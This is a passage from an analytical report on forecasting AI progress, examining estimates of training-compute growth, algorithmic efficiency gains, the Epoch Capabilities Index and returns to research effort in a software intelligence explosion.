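Even Epoch AI blurs this distinction on one of its pages, which lists the growth of "total available computing capacity" as 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI got this number by fitting a line to quarterly sales, so it describes new chips rather than the stock. In October 2026, Epoch AI split the same kind of data into two periods and found growth of roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024. Both rates are outside the earlier interval. The single line had averaged a boom with the slower growth that followed, and the interval measured only how precisely that line fit, so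 it didn't reveal the change.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because training runs last longer. Epoch AI finds that, for models since 2018, the speed of each chip grew about 1.4x a year, the number of chips in a run 1.7x and the length of a run 1.5x. Developers have also devoted a growing share of the world's chips to their largest runs, but neither that share nor the length of runs can grow indefinitely.

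### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap resamples the models but keeps the analyst's choices fixed. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis shows how much those choices can matter. Its researchers fitted the top-ten models from 2010 to May 2024 with three shapes of trend, with and without two unusual game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Those systems had used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. The most recent growth rates came out as follows:

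| Shape of trend | With the AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 5.3x | 5.3x |
| A bend in 2018 | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| A bend and a jump in 2018 | 4.4x | 4.8x |

With the AlphaGo systems included, the 90% interval for growth is 4.9x to 5.7x a year for the straight line and 2.8x to 4.1x for the line with a bend. The intervals do not overlap, although both fits use the same data. Statistical tests clearly favoured some break over a single line, and Epoch AI preferred the 4.2x estimate but warned that it was sensitive to such choices. The estimate for language models also depends on the fit. A single line from 2017 gives about 10x a year for the ten largest, because language models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. After they caught up in mid-2020, growth was about 5x a year.

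Epoch AI rates its individual FLOP estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and puts GPT-4 in the least certain group because it had to rely on secondhand reports. If the errors are independent, they mostly average out, and the scatter they cause already widens the bootstrap interval. Errors shared across the estimates do not average out, and the interval does not account for them. Suppose the estimates are right for 2020 but drift steadily until they are too low by a factor of 3 in 2025. The true slope is then 0.095 OOMs per year higher than the measured one, so a measured growth rate of 5x per year should have been 6.2x. If the estimates drift too high by the same factor, the true rate is 4.0x. The range from 4.0x to 6.2x covers the whole published interval.

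Such a drift is plausible because companies have become more secretive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. When other details are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from how much similar models needed to reach the same benchmark scores. This makes the compute series more dependent on progress in algorithms, and Epoch AI advises excluding these estimates from studies of how compute relates to performance.

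The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suggestion that xAI had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, alongside other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Training compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, well within the interval. If no company had trained anything larger by July 2026, the same calculation would give 3.4x. Some companies probably had but did not disclose it, which outsiders could mistake for a slowdown.

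The trend may also have broken in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The model probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. One model doesn't establish a new trend, and detecting one by regression would take years of data. Epoch AI's fit to just over two years of notable models, released between February 2022 and May 2024, gave growth of 4.4x a year with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

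### How much a change of trend would matter

If a forecast requires 3 orders of magnitude more training compute, reaching it takes 4.3 years at 5x growth a year. At 6x and 4x, the ends of the published interval, it takes 3.9 and 5.0 years, so the statistical error spans about 13 months. If growth fell to 2.5x a year, it would take 7.5 years.

A rate of 2.5x a year corresponds to training budgets growing only as fast as the large cloud companies' total capital spending, which is rising about 70% a year. The Epoch AI dashboard puts the growth in computing power per dollar at 1.49x a year, so compute would grow by 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5x. The dashboard puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, which gives compute growth of 5.2x, close to the measured trend.

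The timing of the change also matters. If growth continued at 5x a year for two more years and then slowed to 2.5x a year, the gap would close in 6.0 years. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, measuring past growth more precisely therefore helps little compared with judging when the rate will change.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

The length of training runs is probably the easiest limit to put a date on. Epoch AI estimates that runs have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude. It also estimates that beyond around 9 months, a developer would do better to wait and start with improved chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5x to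 about 3.6x a year.

Larger compute projects take longer. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next increase, so each round of investment would take longer than the last. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend implied for about 2030 would arrive around 2035. The estimate is rough, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days.

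Spending has since grown faster than that argument assumed. The argument started from growth of 2.2x a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in November 2026 at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Any slowdown from longer lead times had not yet appeared in these companies' budgets.

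Financing is a more distant limit on compute growth than it seemed. Training costs are now growing 3.5x a year, which is harder to sustain than the 2.4x a year since 2016 that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated. Yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Suppliers guaranteed much of the debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a supplier's guarantee, at 8.5% interest. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). You and Bye also note that revenue growing 3x a year would reach the size of today's world economy in about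 six years. Lenders may therefore be willing to finance the next few years of growth, but the trend cannot last much longer than that unless AI transforms the economy.

Power and data-centre capacity are growing more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Because chips have improved, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months by Epoch AI's count, or 3.3x a year. Keeping training runs on a trend of 5x a year therefore means using more of each site, training for longer or linking several sites. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with existing technology, moving data between chips makes a three-month run inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute, or 2.3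 years of growth at 5x a year.

AI companies can postpone a slowdown by giving training a larger share of the compute they already have. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, about half of its total compute went to serving users. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, raising their share to half would multiply training compute by five, equal to one year of growth at the current rate. Epoch AI similarly thinks reallocation could maintain the trend for one or two years. Reallocation would leave less compute for experiments, which might slow the development of better algorithms.

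The leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's total grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion, would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the current trends are likely to continue through 2030. That is possible, but it depends on a good deal of reallocation or much faster economic growth.

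### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

How much a slowdown in compute growth changes forecast dates depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), it does. The paper forecasts the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In METR's data for 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

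Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, and that it rises by γ percent for each 1 percent increase. If g stands for the growth rate of the quantity after it, then

g(Y) = γ [g(C) + g(A)],

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. For A they use the feedback equation from earlier forecasts, but with experimental compute in place of research labour. When that compute grows steadily, g(A) settles at r times its growth rate. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute R, the result is

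g(Y) = γ (1 + r) g(R).

One assumption is that the time horizon grows half as fast if the growth rate of compute halves. The gap formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecast needs 3 OOMs of effective compute and efficiency grows 3x a year. If compute growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year and efficiency growth stays the same, the wait lengthens from 2.6 to 3.4 years. If efficiency growth also slows in the same proportion, measured in OOMs per year, the wait lengthens to 4.5 years.

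The proportional rule works only if γ is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in time horizon should come mainly from compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model's training divided compute between model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

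This is reasonable support for a constant γ over about four orders of magnitude, although the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models. The claim that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress comes from the theory, and the historical data don't test it. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily in those data, so any other steadily growing input would have fit just as well.

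To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025. They took spending figures from the company's tax filings and from Epoch AI, then converted dollars to FLOP by running Cottier and colleagues' cost method in reverse, which meant guessing which chips OpenAI had used and what it paid for them. For the future, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by the technology publication *The Information*. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. For the years after 2030, they assumed growth would continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

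On this path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would be delayed by one year and one due in 2032 by four.

The delays are sensitive to the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, to allow for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the fit improved only from 95% to 97%, but the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference, since halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%.

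For all of these delays, Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour, human or AI, does not limit algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their forecast therefore estimates how long a compute slowdown would delay AI if the feedback loop never took over, and it cannot be evidence that the loop won't take over.

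## 2024–2026: measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the improvement in past models that compute doesn't explain. Since 2024 their central estimates have ranged from about 3x to 60x a year. With 4 orders of magnitude to go and compute growing 5x a year, the gap formula gives 3.4 years at 3x and 1.6 years at 60x.

### The 2024 estimate

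For several years forecasters took their figure for algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. It covered only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the same kind of scaling law for the loss L as the Direct Approach, and let both of its inputs, parameters N and training text D, become more valuable with each year t. In outline:

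L = E + A (N e^(gt))^(−α) + B (D e^(ht))^(−β).

If g is 0.5, a model released a year later performs as if it had e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many parameters. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so overall efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The researchers chose among many variants of the formula by cross-validation, fitting each one to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a bootstrapped 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

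In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho keeps the central estimate of 3x but recalculates the interval with updated data as 1.5x to 64x. The fit also did not reliably show how much of the gain came from g and how much from h. Most of it seemed to come from better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this. The sum of g and h stayed fairly stable.

A more basic problem is that only t represents better methods in the formula, which amounts to assuming that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. For example, if the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. Whitfill estimates that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one, and Ho accepts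 that the objection may be devastating.

### From text prediction to benchmark scores

Loss on ordinary text also misses most of what developers now do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Benchmarks capture more of this, but a single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model has a capability q, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s:

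score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(q − d))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it does not assume the trends the researchers wanted to measure.

The next step relates capability to training compute C:

q = k ln C + b.

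Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at model families in which the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so b is about the same within each family. After excluding distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, they had enough data for three families of four models each, all made by Meta.

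| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x |

(The values are rounded, so the formula only roughly reproduces the last column.) Averaging k over the three families gives 6x a year. The range across all three, including the statistical error within each, is 1x to 50x.

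The estimate is so sensitive to k because k enters it twice. A smaller k leaves more capability growth unexplained by compute, and it also makes each unexplained unit equivalent to more compute. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grows 5x a year, ln C rises by 1.61, which explains 0.27 units at the average k of 0.168. That leaves 0.28 for better methods and data, close to the 0.30 that Ho and colleagues measured. In units of capability, the contribution of methods and data differs only modestly between families, from roughly half to three-quarters of the growth, but converting that share into a compute multiplier gives a range of 4x to 20x.

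Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on much the same data. When they estimated k from all models at once, without separating families, algorithmic progress came out at about 3x a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x, but the two variables rise so closely together that a regression can hardly separate their effects. A direct search for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave a median of 10x and a range of 2x to 400x. The central estimate therefore varies from 3x to 20x depending on the method, and an interval calculated within one method doesn't include that uncertainty.

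Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the rate of algorithmic progress using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x.

All these figures could be too high if developers train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

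### The Epoch Capabilities Index becomes Bayesian

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now draws on 59 benchmarks and includes scores for 264 models. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced the index's frequentist statistics with a Bayesian model. The new model uses the same logistic formula, but it starts with a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and steepness and updates them all together from the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the model also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each AI model's capability distribution as its score, with a 90% credible interval.

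Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by only about one point on average. The main gain is in comparing models. Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities could not have been calculated from a separate interval for each model, because a benchmark that turns out to be harder than expected raises the estimates for both.

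The intervals are relative to the two reference models, which are assigned no uncertainty. The intervals also depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. It models noise with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it records a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the results are sensitive to this cut-off.

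The formula shows why. If μ is the score the model expects and y the recorded score, the probability density contains the factor

(1 − y)^((1−μ)ν − 1),

where ν is larger for less noisy benchmarks. For a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at mid-scale, ν is 24. Recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% then makes it about 145 times stronger evidence that the expected score is 99% rather than 90%. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which are the ones that determine the frontier trend.

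Estimates of algorithmic progress are more sensitive to the choice of k than to errors in the scores. The two reference models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on the 2025 scale and 20 points apart on the index. At the average k, a tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to roughly 10 points, and a one-point error to about 0.1 OOMs of compute. Switching from the k of Llama 2 to that of Llama 3.1 changes the estimate of algorithmic progress by 0.7 OOMs a year. The new intervals cover neither k nor the compute estimates, so most of the uncertainty remains even with a more careful index.

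### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

The highest estimates measure how quickly later developers can reach an existing capability with less compute. One such estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *A Rosetta Stone* was mainly meant to measure how much improved methods contribute at the frontier.

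Catch-up is easier to observe. MIRI measured it using the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of score thresholds, MIRI found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The median slope showed that the compute needed fell by 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. An average weighted towards the thresholds that MIRI researcher Aaron Scher trusted more was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60x. Scher's overall judgement was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

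Each line is based on only a few models, and one threshold produced a rate of about 30,000x a year. A single model that used compute inefficiently can distort a slope if it was the first to reach its threshold. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, a year's improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. When Scher left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

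Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would probably overstate progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how others reached it, and can train on the larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting how cheaply other developers will be able to copy today's models, but a takeoff forecast needs the frontier rate. Measuring that rate requires knowing how well a model built with old methods and today's compute would perform, which nobody has observed.

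Ho's best guess, 10x a year, falls between the frontier and catch-up estimates. He put it above the older 3x estimate mainly because it includes post-training, for which public compute data are scarce. A study he wrote with Arden Berg found that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as a tenfold increase in compute would provide. Epoch AI also finds that the index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But if much of that acceleration came from one invention, a rate measured over those years will hold only if developers keep making advances as large.

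Ho is also somewhat reassured that different methods all produce fast rates. He adds one comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute but did much better on a general-knowledge test. The comparison implies algorithmic progress of 2x to 5x a year. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these studies share Epoch AI's compute estimates and many of the same models.

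The estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Measure that stays fixed | Models | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, statistical) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | METR's, 2019–2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%, statistical) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | Frontier models, with k from three Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x (range across families) |
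| MIRI | Score threshold | Cheapest to train, 2023–2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%, judgement) |
| Epoch AI | Any given capability | Review of the estimates above | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%, judgement) |

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these studies express algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. That makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose an old method has slope k₁ and constant b₁ in the equation for q, and a new one has k₂ and b₂. To match the new method at compute C, the old one would need compute C′, where

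C′/C = C^((k₂−k₁)/k₁) × e^((b₂−b₁)/k₁).

When the slopes are equal, the first factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every value of C. When the new method has a steeper slope, the saving grows with C, so it has no single value.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and compared their losses. One comparison was between a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

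Between those two points, the saving grows roughly as C^0.42. At that rate, it would reach about 14,000x at 10²³ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives more than 20,000x. Most of the saving comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from Chinchilla rebalancing, a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text. The other innovations they tested added little, and their benefits did not seem to grow with scale.

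If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the result of using a few inventions with more and more compute. With an exponent of 0.42, a fivefold increase in compute almost doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even without any new ideas. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A researcher who uses an earlier transformer as the baseline will not count that doubling, because the earlier transformer already has the steeper slope.

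Ho thinks the result deserves considerable weight but doesn't settle the matter. The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷, so the claim about 10²³ FLOP extrapolates by at least five orders of magnitude. Savings could depend on scale in some ranges and not in others. Gundlach and colleagues get 2.23x a year at 10²³ FLOP, well below Ho's 10x, but they leave out post-training and take the contribution of better data from other studies. Ho suggests that a wider set of innovations or a larger scale might raise the figure.

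Ho's other explanation for the fast rates is better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and to synthetic data, generated by other models to target the skills developers wanted. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho argues that this explanation also fits the past year better, because capabilities kept improving while training compute grew little. However, he is not convinced that better data fully accounts for the measured rates, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

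Existing records are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Ho and colleagues wanted to check whether capability at a fixed compute budget rises faster when that budget is larger, but they had too few frontier models at different scales. The direct test would be to repeat Gundlach's experiments with far more compute and with both old and new training data.

### The algorithmic remainder

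Dividing the annual growth in effective compute by the annual growth in training compute gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute grows 12x a year and training compute grows 4x, efficiency grows 3x. If training compute grows 6x, efficiency grows 2x. An error in the growth of training compute therefore changes the estimate of algorithmic progress, but it doesn't affect a forecast that uses only effective compute. At 12x a year, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 3.7 years to close in both cases.

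The cancellation works only if the total is measured independently. The 12x in Crox's update of the Full Takeoff Model was not, because he multiplied an estimate of compute growth by an estimate of algorithmic progress, and an error in either one would change the product. Researchers can measure the growth of capability independently, but they then have to convert it into effective compute.

The time horizon gives one such conversion. It doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year, and in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's data each 1% increase in compute lengthened it by about 0.45%. Effective compute must then have grown 10^(0.516/0.45), or about 14x, a year. The benchmark scale gives others: 0.55 units a year divided by k, with the result as a power of e. Dividing each total by compute growth leaves these rates of algorithmic progress:

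| Conversion | Effective compute | If compute grows 4x | 5x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, slope 0.45 | 14x | 3.5x | 2.8x | 2.3x |
| Benchmarks, k from Llama 2 | 16x | 3.9x | 3.1x | 2.6x |
| Benchmarks, average k | 26x | 6.6x | 5.3x | 4.4x |
| Benchmarks, k from Llama 3.1 | 98x | 24x | 20x | 16x |

Varying compute growth over its whole published range (across a row) changes the remainder by a factor of 1.5, while changing the conversion (down a column) changes it by a factor of about 7. This larger error also changes the total, so it does not cancel when compute and efficiency are combined. It does cancel if the forecaster measures the gap on the same capability scale. For example, a gap of 1.65 units closes in three years at 0.55 units a year, whatever the value of k.

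This makes extrapolating capability directly the safest choice for a short forecast, as long as compute and methods keep contributing in the same proportions. The split matters when one of them changes. In the 12x example, compute growth might fall to 2.5x a year while algorithmic progress continues as before. If the original split was 4x from compute and 3x from algorithms, effective compute then grows 7.5x a year and the 4-OOM gap takes 4.6 years to close. If it was 6x and 2x, effective compute grows 5x a year and the gap takes 5.7 years.

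It matters most in a feedback loop that runs through algorithms alone. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so only the remainder enters the feedback equation. The table shows how the starting rate of algorithmic progress changes the outcome when β is 1 and r is given:

| Efficiency growth at the start | Time to gain 4 OOMs, r = 1 | Time to infinity, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
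| 2x a year | 13.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 3x a year | 8.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 10x a year | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on how fast AI has been improving and still differ by years in their forecasts of progress on a fixed stock of chips. In practice they would also disagree about r, since estimates of r use the same history of algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, algorithmic progress would slow once compute stopped growing, so the loop would start more slowly than any of the measured rates suggests.

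## 2024–2026: estimating the returns to research effort

If AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. This hasn't happened yet, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the research, by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. The central estimates for the most relevant fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but most of the intervals include 1, and the measures of both effort and improvement are rough.

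### From two growth rates to r

When algorithmic efficiency A and research effort E both grow steadily, the feedback equation requires β g(A) = λ g(E), where g is a growth rate. Therefore

r = λ/β = g(A) / g(E).

Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year. Efficiency then doubles 1.33 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.33, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r), or 1.7, times as much work as the one before. A human workforce has to grow by that factor to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace. An automated workforce would double with every doubling of efficiency, which exceeds the 1.7-fold growth required.

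In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a rough calculation of this kind for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large datasets, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7% a year, which suggests an r of around 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this number, and degree counts are a poor measure of how many people were improving algorithms.

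### Why λ and β are hard to tell apart

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Data from a period of steady growth can't separate them. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 predicts the same history as a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1.0.

To separate λ from β, researchers need effort to change suddenly. If a field's workforce doubled overnight, its growth rate would jump by a factor of 2^λ and then fall back as ideas got harder to find. Researchers could estimate λ from the size of the jump and β from the speed of the decline. But for most fields they have only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years, not a year-by-year record.

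In 2024, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* dealt with this through Bayesian inference. It started with a broad prior probability distribution over the parameters and updated it with the average growth rate, which it compares to updating on a single data point. Every pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits that observation about equally well, so the update narrows down r, but which of those pairs count as likely depends largely on the prior. One data point is also too few to check whether the equation fits.

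Ho and Whitfill used the same method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). Their estimates of λ average 1.40 across three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Earlier estimates had the same feature, which they call unrealistic and attribute to a lack of data. They hope the method's estimate of r is still roughly right when its estimates of λ and β are wrong.

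### The estimates

Epoch AI had a detailed record for one program, the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI's researchers converted those gains into equivalent increases in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is slightly more than one standard error away.

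For four other fields, they measured effort by the number of different authors publishing relevant work. Ho and Whitfill later counted papers instead, and added language models:

| Field | r, 2024 estimate | r, 90% interval in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.73 to 2.09 |
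| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Language models | | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The central estimates of r from November 2025 range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. If the logarithm of r is normally distributed, the intervals imply about a 74% chance that r is above 1 in computer vision and a 97% chance in language models.

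Epoch AI gave the chess result the most weight because chess had the best data. Eth and Davidson gave more weight to computer vision because it is closer to the most advanced AI. Both choices are reasonable, but they put r on opposite sides of the threshold. Software still seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole, for which Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 0.25.

The high figure for language models depends heavily on how Ho and Whitfill measured effort. They counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning, but language models also benefit from work in other fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute K and staff L from 2022 to 2025. If ε is the share of research output due to compute, the formula becomes

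r = g(A) / [ε g(K) + (1 − ε) g(L)].

One estimate uses annual growth of 3.7x for compute, 2.3x for staff and 3x for efficiency. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With ε at 0.67, r is about 0.96, which is half the estimate from paper counts and just under the threshold.

This formula also shows how errors in estimating algorithmic progress affect r. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10x a year instead of 3x, which would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0. At the ends of his 80% interval, 2x and 50x a year, r would be 0.6 and 3.4. By comparison, varying ε across the range that Ho and Whitfill consider, 0.59 to 0.75, only changes r from 0.99 to 0.93. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms have improved therefore makes it uncertain whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

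### Biases in both directions

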